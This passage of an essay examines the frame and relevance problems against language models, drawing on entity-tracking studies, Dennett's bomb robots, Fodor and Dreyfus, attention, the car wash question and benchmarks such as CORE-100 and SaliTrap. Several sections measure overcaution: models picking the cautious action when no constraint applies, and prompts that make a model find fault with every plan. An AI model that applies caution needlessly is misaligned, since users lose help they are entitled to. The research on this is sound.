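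Researchers call this ability in language models state tracking or entity tracking. In a common test, the model reads a description of what is in each of seven boxes and then a list of changes. For example, the peach starts in Box 1 and the apple in Box 0. Someone puts a watch into Box 1, removes a jar from Box 2 and moves the apple to Box 1. The model must then complete a sentence about what Box 1 contains, and the correct answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. A model that ignored all the changes would still be right about the untouched boxes, so a good score on those means little unless the model also gets the changed boxes right.

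A model could do this task in at least two ways. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) contrasts them using an example in which two objects swap places. The model might update its representation of the whole situation immediately after the swap, as people may do when they picture a scene, or do so later.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found evidence that models work out where an object is only when asked. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity, on the last word before the model answers. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30 percent of the time (chance was about 12 percent), while probes for whether an object was in the box the question asked about were right almost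 90 percent of the time (chance was 50 percent). The model apparently kept no running record of all the boxes. When asked, it gathered the relevant facts from the text all at once rather than replaying the changes in order.

This makes the frame problem look surprisingly easy. The original description remains in the model's input, so the model can still look up anything that no later sentence changes. Symbolic programs often used a similar method, called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which modifies only the parts of the program's record that an action affects.

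The difficulty is in handling the changes. Tang and colleagues found that when the models were instructed to remove the jar from Box 2, they suppressed "jar" as an answer in general instead of recording that it had left Box 2. This would probably cause mistakes if Box 5 also held a jar, which the removal should not affect. The researchers used the mechanism to predict several kinds of failure, confirmed that the models made them, and partly fixed the problem by cancelling the suppression.

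Models can also make the classic mistake of misjudging what an action changes. *ProRAC* (2025) describes a method in which a language model works out the new state of the world after each action. The model sometimes changed the states of objects unrelated to the action and sometimes failed to update objects the action affected. Rewriting the whole state at every step creates opportunities for error that a model avoids by looking back at the original text.

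The most favourable evidence comes from *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), which used naturalistic stories. Both people and models became less accurate as the situations grew more complex, but larger models did better, and the best were more accurate than people. The researchers also tested the models on stories with made-up words and improbable objects, to see whether they were relying on where things usually go. Earlier work had found robust tracking only in large models trained on a lot of computer code, but this study found it in models with fewer than a billion weights.

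The failures that Tang and colleagues found may not matter much for the best models of 2026. The models they tested were older, mostly small, and had to answer immediately, while newer ones can write out intermediate steps. But writing out the steps could lead to the errors described in *ProRAC*, so researchers should measure how often each system loses track over a long series of events.

As an objection to machine judgment, though, the narrow frame problem fails. It assumes that a machine can know what an action leaves unchanged only if someone writes down each thing that doesn't change. Reiter showed that this is false wherever people can list the causes of change, and learned models follow ordinary stories without such a list. Neither result settles the relevance problem, which is the philosophers' wider version of the frame problem.

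## The relevance problem: deciding what matters among everything known

Before a robot acts, it has to think about some of the facts it knows and ignore the rest. *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, illustrates how hard this is with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room where the battery sits on a wagon with a time bomb.

The first robot, R1, works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out. It pulls the wagon out in time, but the bomb comes out too. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon, but made the mistake of considering only the effect it wanted.

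The designers therefore make their next robot, R1D1, deduce the side effects of its plans as well. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. R1D1 fails because it treats every consequence as worth deducing.

The last robot, R2D1, has a method for labelling consequences as relevant or irrelevant, so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications, and then the bomb goes off. R2D1 has to examine each consequence to label it, so the method doesn't spare it from examining the irrelevant ones.

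Better labels would not have saved the robot. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, as saying that a logical system given rules about relevance still derives all the unwanted conclusions, and also derives statements about how irrelevant they are. Dennett concluded that a robot must be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and still picks the right things to consider.

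More knowledge would not have helped either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. For example, the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. Only the fact about the bomb matters, and R1D1 still has to find it among the others.

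People constantly pick out what matters from everything they know. Someone making a turkey sandwich relies on mayonnaise not dissolving knives without ever thinking about it, but would stop at once if they learned that the turkey was poisoned. Minsky and the psychologist Roger Schank tried to give programs this ability by storing descriptions of typical situations, each with a list of what normally matters. Dennett objected that such a program does well while events follow the description, but when they don't, it behaves like an insect trapped in its instincts until a designer adds a patch.

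Nobody can list in advance everything a problem statement would have to rule out. John McCarthy made this point with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. If you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter. If you tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak.

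### Fodor's argument from holism

Jerry Fodor, the inventor of fridgeons, thought that relevance was fatal to the theory that the mind is a computer. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, reconstructs his reasoning, which comes to roughly this:

1. To decide what to believe, one has to judge which of one's other beliefs are relevant.
2. Any belief can be relevant to any other, given the right background beliefs.
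3. So whether a belief is relevant depends on the whole set of beliefs.
4. A computation responds only to local properties, meaning the form of the symbols it is working on.
5. So the only sure way for a computation to judge relevance is to go through the whole set, which would take far too long.
6. People judge relevance quickly and fairly well.
7. Therefore people don't do it by computation.

Chow has a good example to support the claim that anything can be relevant to anything else, even when the two seem unrelated. The result of tonight's football game affects whether there is beer in your friend's fridge if the winners are your friend's favourite team and your friend drinks too much whenever they win.

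This example also shows why checking every combination of beliefs takes so long. The example depends on three beliefs taken together (who won, whom the friend supports, and how the friend celebrates). A person with a million beliefs has about 167 quadrillion groups of three, and a computer that checked a billion groups a second would need about five years to check them all.

Fodor's conclusion was about people. It becomes an objection to machines if one adds that machines can only compute, so no machine can judge relevance as people do. The step about the "only sure way" is doubtful, because people don't have a sure way either.

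### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, shared Bar-Hillel's worry about how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the relevant ones. His argument that rules can't do this has a different structure from Fodor's:

1. To act sensibly, a program must pick out the facts that are relevant in its present context.
2. So it must first recognise what context it is in.
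3. It can recognise a context only by the context's relevant features.
4. Which features are relevant depends on a wider context.
5. So it must first recognise the wider context, and the same problem arises again, without end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The relevant change is that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is now bare where the cup stood if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer can write a rule for each job, but then the robot needs another rule for telling which job it is doing, and that rule will depend on features that matter only in some households or at some times of day.

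The regress stops if a system can recognise some contexts without first applying a rule. People must be able to do this, or they could never recognise any context. Dreyfus agreed, and thought the human sense of relevance is a kind of know-how. His argument is therefore a good one against rules for relevance, but it counts against machines only if machines need such rules.

A programmer could also stop the regress by giving the program a fixed set of starting features. Dreyfus replied that this works only where someone has decided in advance what can matter. His example was Pengi, a program that played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. When a block came close, the program followed a rule to kick it. Dreyfus said that programs like this "finesse rather than solve" the problem, and the same seems true of any program whose designers have already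 listed what could be relevant.

### The reply from bounded rationality

The usual reply to Fodor is that people have limited time and often overlook things, so a machine only has to do about as well as they do. Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for searching until you find something good enough and then stopping. Psychologists have since described many such shortcuts, or heuristics. *Classical computational models* (Samuels, 2018) describes one in which a person deciding which of two cities is larger uses the best clue that distinguishes them and ignores everything else. If only one is a national capital, for example, the person might pick that one.

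A heuristic of this kind doesn't rule out any belief in advance, since any clue might be the best one, but it leaves most of them unexamined. In earlier work that Chow quotes, Samuels wrote that "guarantees are beside the point", because people presumably do fail when a question requires them to consult too many of their beliefs. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* similarly objects that Fodor's argument depends on a standard of rationality that nobody could meet.

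This objection seems right. If good judgment required going through everything one believes, people wouldn't have it either, because they don't have enough time to do that, even if their thinking isn't computation.

Fodor had two answers. The first was that choosing a heuristic is itself a judgment of relevance, which needs another heuristic, and so on. Chow finds this weak, because a few surface features of a problem could trigger the right heuristic, or the heuristic could be built in, so there would be nothing to choose. Fodor's second and better answer was that a heuristic saves time by stopping early, and something has to determine where it stops. He called knowing when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem".

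Chow illustrates this answer with a deliberately silly heuristic, which is to consider only the top three items on your grocery list, whatever the question. This is very fast and almost always useless. An explanation of how a mind limits what it considers must therefore also explain how it picks the right things to consider. Search engines have the same limitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first had to decide that bananas and mandolins were relevant.

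Chow thinks people don't find everything that is relevant, and that even scientists manage it only slowly and in teams. He thinks people get by because their knowledge is well organised. Someone looking for a Sherlock Holmes story among hundreds of books will find it quickly if they are sorted by author, but even a clever search method won't help much if they are unsorted. Chow admits he can only roughly suggest how the mind keeps its knowledge in order.

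He also argues that heuristics work so well in computer programs because the programmers have already decided what is relevant to the task. That was a fair description of most programs at the time, but it doesn't fit a language model, because nobody labeled its training text to show what was relevant to what.

### Whether neural networks escape

Philosophers were arguing about whether neural networks could solve the relevance problem long before language models existed. Horgan and Tienson (1994) suggested that we might solve it by thinking of a network as a dynamical system, whose state changes according to mathematical laws rather than by applying rules to symbols. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, disagreed and concluded that the problem is just as serious for networks as for symbolic AI. They doubted that patterns spread over many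 connections, which is how networks store information, could hold large amounts of information with a complex structure, or that the small networks of the day would still work at a realistic size.

The Stanford Encyclopedia cites their paper and Samuels's 2010 paper for the view that networks have the frame problem too. Chow's 2013 paper hardly discusses networks, but his sketch of how the mind might organise its knowledge, with activation spreading between connected representations, looks a lot like a network.

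Language models hold an enormous amount of structured information, so the doubt about size, though reasonable in 1998, has turned out to be mistaken. But a system must also find the right piece of knowledge at the right time. Dennett remarked that a walking encyclopedia "will walk over a cliff" if it cannot do this, and storing more knowledge does not solve the problem.

Networks have a better answer to the regress of contexts. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, noted that the designer of a network supplies examples of situations paired with responses, and no rules relating one feature to another. A network trained this way doesn't need a rule for recognising its context, so the regress never starts. It passes each input through a fixed number of layers and produces a response. That response may be wrong, but the regress argument was supposed to show that a machine could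 never produce any response unless someone fixed the relevant features for it. Dreyfus had other reasons, concerning needs and bodies, to doubt that a network would respond as people do.

### How attention works

Attention is the part of a language model that looks most like a judgment of relevance. Millière and Buckner describe it as computing, for each token, a weighted combination of information from other tokens, where the weights reflect relevance in context. In their example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the model has to connect "it" with "class".

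Inside the network, each token is a vector, which is a list of numbers. To update the vector for "it", the model does the following:

1. It multiplies the vector for "it" by a table of learned weights to get a *query*. It multiplies the vector for every available token by two other tables to get a *key* and a *value*. Roughly speaking, the query represents what kind of information would help to interpret "it", the key represents what kind a token has, and the value is the information itself.
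2. It gives each token a score by multiplying the query and that token's key number by number, adding up the results, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of the key.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight for a score s is eˢ divided by the sum of these exponentials for all the tokens. This conversion has the name *softmax*.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds them together, and uses the total to update the vector for "it".

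For all the tokens at once, this is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values. When the model generates text, each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens.

Suppose there are only three tokens, and "class" scores 2, "student" scores 1 and "chose" scores 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by this total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the new information comes from "class". If "class" had scored 5, its weight would have been about 0.98, and the other two words would have contributed almost nothing. Real models do this many times in parallel in every layer, with different learned tables each time.

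Attention, like R2D1, processes irrelevant items, because the model scores every token. But this work is finite, whereas R2D1 had an endless supply of consequences to examine. A text of 1,000 tokens has only about 500,000 pairs made up of a token and itself or an earlier one, and scoring each pair takes a small amount of arithmetic. The model does a fixed amount of computation and then produces its next token, whether or not it has found what matters.

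Attention is therefore a counterexample to Fodor's step from local computation to an impossibly long search. Every multiplication is local in his sense. But by the later layers, the vectors for "it" and "class" already reflect the words that came before them, so the score depends on the surrounding text as well as on the two words. Together, these local steps produce a weighting that is sensitive to context, and the amount of computation they require is known in advance.

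Attention can weigh only what is in the text. In the car wash question, the deciding fact isn't in the text, so it has to come from the trained weights. A model that writes out its reasoning can state the fact and then attend to it like any other words, but it has to come up with the fact first.

The model doesn't search its trained weights one belief at a time, so Fodor's worry about time doesn't arise there either. That still leaves Chow's question of whether the right facts come up. For a learned model, the answer depends on how well training has organised its knowledge, which one can't tell from the formula.

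### Asking a model what matters

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test models on the problem directly. The model plays a city guide and is given ten facts about the city, including that a car has broken down on the street, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, vehicle inspections are delaying trains, and mimosa is in bloom in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the choice of route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor would like to take a train to a museum after the library. This is the best part of the test because it makes the previously irrelevant train delays matter.

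Oka gave the prompt five times to each of 13 models or model versions. GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60, with ten points for each of six qualities, such as selecting relevant information and explaining clearly. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The nine small open models averaged between 0 and 28.

The scores are not very reliable. GPT-4o graded its own answers along with its competitors', and although Oka hid the names, it might still have scored answers in its own style higher. Four of the small models gave the same answer word for word all five times, and some of the zeros were for giving no answer. The prompt also omits where anything is in relation to the library, so it is hard to see how a model's route could be wrong.

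The main problem, which better marking would not fix, is that the prompt asks what is relevant. R1 failed because it never considered the fact that the bomb was on the wagon. Asking R1 whether that fact affected its plan would have picked out the relevant fact for it, which was the hard part. The list also has only ten items, so a model can use R2D1's method of considering every one, which works in a small enough world.

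A high score shows that a model can sort stated facts by relevance when asked. R2D1 could do that too, given enough time, though the models do it in seconds. The score doesn't show that a model would act on the right fact if the prompt had only asked for directions. To find out, a tester has to set a task without mentioning relevance and see what the model does.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics provides much better evidence. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities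 certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

This bears on relevance because nobody knew which parts of mathematics would settle the question. Fodor modeled his claim that anything might be relevant on science, where a fact from one field can decide a question in another. Mathematics is similar, and it contains far more theorems and methods than anyone could try one by one.

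The system must have chosen promising moves far more often than chance would allow, because it could not have tried every sequence of moves until the checker accepted one. Even a fifty-step proof with a hundred possible moves at each step would have 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, and this proof was much longer.

Alpöge did some of the choosing. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So the proof isn't evidence that Claude would have found the right approach alone. But one person is unlikely to have picked out everything relevant in a proof of that size.

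OpenAI's system proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined, and this proof supports the same conclusion. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, outside experts who accepted the proof, complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. The complaint is fair, but it also suggests that the system made good use of what was already known.

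These proofs refute the general claim that no computer can find what is relevant to a problem in an open-ended store of knowledge. They don't show that a computer can do this in everyday life, because mathematics with a proof checker is unusually forgiving in two ways.

The external checker solves Hamlet's problem because the system can stop once the checker accepts its proof. If the system follows an irrelevant idea, it wastes some computing time, finds that the proof doesn't go through, and tries another. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein confirmed a later version of the proof that had only 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. There are several ways to shorten a proof, but the original probably contained a great deal that it didn't need, and this did no harm. R1, by contrast, had only one attempt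 and got no sign of its mistake until the explosion.

A mathematical statement is also complete, so once a proof follows from the axioms, no further fact can undo it. A plan to cross a river is different, because the man who asks about bridges and leaky boats may raise a fact that changes it. In everyday life the decisive fact is often one that nobody stated, and no checker detects that it is missing.

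In everyday cases, then, models at most appear to overcome the relevance objection. They usually respond sensibly to ordinary requests, which they couldn't do if they were as helpless as Dennett's robots. But most ordinary requests resemble many others in the training data, so a model could do well on them by relying on what usually matters. To distinguish this from a real sense of relevance, we need cases in which something unusual and unstated decides the answer.

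### Doing it and explaining it

Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" are sensitive to what is relevant in context. Building a system with that sensitivity is a different problem. Dreyfus and Fodor switched freely between the two problems. This did little harm in their time because the only known way to give a program an ability was to work out how the ability functions and write it down.

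Developers can train a model to pick out what matters without knowing how it does so, much as Turing expected of the teacher of his child machine. So the lack of an explanation of how a machine could judge relevance is no longer evidence that no machine can. A machine that judges relevance well may also teach us little about how people do it. The title of Dennett's "Cognitive Wheels" refers to this possibility. Wheels are an excellent way of getting around, but hardly any animal has them, and a cognitive wheel is a design that works without resembling anything in the mind. The attention mechanism in large language models may be an example.

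Researchers have begun to explain some of what models do. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is good evidence that the model uses that information rather than merely containing it. But verb agreement is a narrow ability with known rules. Explaining how a model retrieves a relevant but unstated fact about a car or a bomb would be much harder, partly because there is no list of the facts it might have needed.

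The lack of an explanation matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. An engineer who knew how a model selects what to consider could predict which situations would cause it to make mistakes. Without that knowledge, people have to find those situations by trial, and a long record of sensible answers in ordinary cases is weak evidence of how the model will perform in unusual ones.

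## Experiments on requirements that a question leaves unsaid

The car wash question dates from February 2026, when a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking. The post spread widely, partly because the question is easy.

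In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) put the question to 53 models the same month, asking each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 never were. Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, gave the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent said drive. Seven of the models did better.

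The wrong answers were all based on much the same reasoning, that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Some of the right answers were based on reasoning that was no better. Perplexity's Sonar output the argument that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace them causes pollution, and that driving is therefore cleaner. Its ten later runs contained the same argument but each ended with the conclusion that one should walk.

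Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's perfect score is also puzzling, because it is a small, cheap model and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only four out of ten. It may have inferred that the car has to be there, or it may just tend to answer "drive". Repeating the same question can't show which explanation is right.

### Why "drive" is ambiguous

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, designed their experiments around the problem that a model can answer correctly without recognizing an unstated requirement. Suppose two models are asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash to get a car washed. One answers "drive" because the car has to be there, and the other because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to walk-or-drive questions. Both are marked correct. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card would distinguish them, because the first model would answer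 "walk" and the second would still answer "drive".

The researchers first looked at how the decision changes with distance. They used seven models whose weights are public, which let them read off the exact probability of each answer and compute a score:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. The researchers computed the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to a car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. For the coffee shop, the score should fall as the distance grows, since people walk to nearby cafés and drive to distant ones. For the car wash, it should be negative at every distance.

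None of the seven models treated the requirement as decisive. The car wash curve had the same shape as the coffee curve but was lower. Qwen3-32B, a typical case, scored 8.4 for coffee at 10 metres (odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking) and 4.9 for the car wash (about 130 to 1). It started to prefer driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The purpose of the trip therefore affected the model's decision only about as much as a somewhat longer distance would have.

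Six of the seven models preferred walking to the car wash in all six wordings of the question. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six. Its curve had the same shape as the others', but its preference for walking was weak even for a café 10 metres away, so a small shift toward driving was enough to produce the right answer. In Wunderlich's test, where it also had to give a reason, the same model was right only once in ten tries.

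These sweeps are limited because the models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. A curve with the wrong shape also may not always be a problem. When Li and colleagues varied the price of a cheaper shop that couldn't do the job, the curves again had similar shapes, but five of six models chose correctly at every price because they gave the requirement enough weight. Giving a requirement a very large weight works as well as treating it as a rule, unless other considerations outweigh it.

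### Pairs of questions that differ by a word

To see how common such mistakes are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, and ran it on 14 models. Each scenario combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of hidden constraint. For example, the shop may be closed or may not offer the service. On the 142 basic scenarios in which the constraint applied, the models averaged 84 percent accuracy. They did worst, at 62 percent, when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. On the other kinds of constraint they scored 82 to 93 percent. Accuracy also fell as the cue got stronger. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, it averaged 84 percent with a weak cue, 76 percent with a medium one and 70 percent with a strong one.

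HOB also has versions with the constraint removed, but the rewriting changed much else, so a difference in the answers could have several causes. The researchers therefore made a second, more careful benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of scenarios. The two versions in a pair never differ in length by more than two words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right answer, because a couch is too heavy to carry.

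To establish the right answers, five raters from a pool of 22 trained annotators chose the better action in each version of each scenario. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five raters agreed on each version and two other people confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. They kept 100 of 141 candidates, and fixed both the rules and the selected scenarios before running any model on them.

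They then scored each model on both halves of the pairs. Let pA be how often it picks the cautious action (driving, say) when the constraint applies, and pR how often it picks the same action when the constraint is gone. Its selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

A perfect model would score 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always says "drive" would score 1 − 1 = 0, although a test with only the first half of each pair would give it 100 percent. These are some of the results, from models as they stood in July 2026:

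| | Constraint applies (pA) | Constraint removed (pR) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Always "drive" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

(The first two values of S differ by 0.01 from what the rounded columns give.)

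Claude Opus 4.6 scores a perfect 1.00 in the first column, the same as the model that always says "drive". Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, which is good but only fourth among the ten models tested. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the cautious action whether or not there was a reason to. GPT-5.4's selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so the usual scoring method overrated them all.

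The models also still made the ordinary car wash mistake. Averaged over the ten models, pA was 0.73 for scenarios where an object has to be at the destination, and at least 0.92 for every other kind. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47 percent of its attempts at these object scenarios, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time.

The human score is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to pick the scenarios and to compute the score. People would probably score lower on pairs that others had chosen. Selectivity also weights both kinds of mistake equally. Driving a lamp across town wastes a little petrol, while walking to the car wash means the car doesn't get washed, so a cautious default may be sensible. But a model that has only this default isn't noticing what the situation requires, and it will be wrong whenever the less cautious choice is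 correct.

### Tasks that can't be done at all

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 items with impossible steps hidden inside long practical requests. In one item, workers must move 300 kilograms of sand by hand using a funnel with an open bottom. The model is given the distance, walking speed, load per trip and price per trip, and asked how many trips the workers need and what the job will cost. It should point out that the sand will run out of the funnel rather than work out a plan.

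Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5 percent of the time, eight models were below 30 percent, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8 percent. The more numbers a request contained, the worse the models did.

These figures are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, they selected items that made models fail. They ran each draft on one of four strong models. If the model missed the trap, the draft could go into the benchmark. Otherwise, another model rewrote the draft to hide the trap better. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among those four models, so the selection worked partly against them. They still came first and second, which suggests their lead over the other models is real.

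The marking was also strict. An answer failed if it said early on that the plan was impossible but then did the sums anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44 percent of its answers and stopped after the warning in 27 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 13.5 percent and stopped after the warning in 54.8 percent. Doing the sums after a clear warning is odd, but the user still learns about the funnel.

### Having the fact and not using it

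Both groups think the models know the relevant facts but fail to apply them. Wu and colleagues took the answers in which four of the models had recognised the trap but complied anyway, and asked those models about the fact alone. The models answered correctly at least 90 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had already mentioned the problem in their first answers. It doesn't show whether they knew the fact when they didn't mention the problem, which is when they might not have known it.

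CORE-100 gives better evidence. Its scenarios also came in a version with the requirement stated, for instance that the couch is far too heavy to carry. With this clause, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 87 to 98 percent and Llama 4 Scout's from 80 to 97 percent. Adding an irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. So the models could use the relevant fact when it was stated. The clause didn't tell them which action to take, so they must also have inferred what follows from the couch being heavy.

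Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether the constraint applied. On scenarios not used in training, the probes were right 94.5 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied internal activity from a run in which the prompt stated the constraint into a run in which it didn't. This multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 in Qwen3-14B. It had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B, so a network can apparently contain information that a probe can detect but that doesn't influence what the network does next.

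The paper's test scores need more caution. It finds that GPT-5.4 scores only 3 points lower when the constraint is removed, whereas *The Model Says Walk* finds a drop of 22 points. It also reports that models apply absent constraints far more often when they reason before answering. That would be important if true, but it needs checking with scoring that doesn't depend on how a grader reads the answers.

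Models can answer a question wrongly even when the prompt states the deciding constraint. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026) describes 500 everyday questions of this kind, each with two options. Models sometimes followed a tempting cue instead of the constraint, and their error rates ranged from 3.6 percent for a Gemini model to 36.4 percent for DeepSeek's model.

### Whether prompting helps

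If the models have the knowledge, a reminder to use it might fix the problem. Jo tested this on the original question with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got it wrong in all 20 tries without help. Telling the model that the user's car was parked in the driveway raised its score to 30 percent. Telling it instead to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, raised the score to 85 percent. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

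The order seems to matter, because a requirement that the model writes down after its answer cannot affect that answer. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo found that the same instructions worked 100 times out of 100 on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Jo put them inside the much longer instructions of a commercial interview-coaching program, the score fell to 30 percent or zero, depending on the user profile. The longer instructions encouraged the model to lead with its conclusion. In one answer it recommended walking and then explained, correctly, that the car had to be there.

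Jo tested one question and never removed the constraint, so the instructions may have taught the model to favour driving. SaliTrap has the same limitation on a larger scale. Wu and colleagues told two models to check, before answering, whether the tools and conditions made the task possible. GLM-5.1's avoidance rate rose from 26 to 57 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13 to 43 percent, and they conclude that simple prompting can correct much of the problem. Li and colleagues tried three fairly similar prompts on four models and found almost no benefit. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by more than chance could explain, and only by 0.04.

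The most likely explanation is that the two groups measured different things. Every item in SaliTrap contains a trap, and the paper reports no scores on matching requests without one, so a prompt that made a model find fault with every plan would not lower the model's score. One could test for this by replacing the funnel with a bucket and seeing whether the model still objects. Selectivity includes this check. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the main resource or place in the question was unavailable, it was right about as often as before when the constraint applied. But it chose the cautious action 31 percentage points more often when the constraint didn't apply, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

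The studies also differ in where models started. Scores began at 13 to 26 percent in Wu's prompting experiment, but were already close to the maximum on the first half of CORE-100's pairs, which left little room for improvement. Another difference is that SaliTrap's prompts come close to revealing that there is a trap. Some of the gain is probably real, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine how much.

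Scoring both halves of a pair can introduce grading errors. Researchers often use a second model to grade answers and tell it what the question is testing. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the original constraint and had it grade answers to scenarios from which they had removed that constraint. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question and the right answer, it made no mistakes.

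### "People get it wrong too"

More than a quarter of the people in Rapidata's sample said they would walk. Defenders of the models say this shows that the car wash question is a trick, and that failing it doesn't reveal a lack of common sense.

Some of those people were surely not paying attention, since they had two buttons and no reason to think hard. But inattention can't easily explain the whole figure. If everyone who read the question had answered correctly and the rest had pressed a button at random, the random group would have had to be 57 percent of the sample. A good number of people probably did what the models did and chose based on the short distance. A version of the car wash scenario also failed validation as a candidate for CORE-100, though that may have been because of its wording.

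The reply is fair up to a point, since a machine that judges relevance about as well as people do is enough to answer Fodor, and by that standard a few models passed this question in February 2026. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the other 46. People who tap "walk" on a phone would be unlikely to set off on foot to wash their car, or would realise the mistake at the front door. A software agent may carry out the whole plan without encountering anything that shows the car is needed. Models' mistakes are also more uniform than people's. If a quarter of human advisers would get something wrong, a second opinion will often help, but asking the question again of one of the 33 models that failed all ten times will probably produce the same answer, even in a new conversation.

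### Newer models

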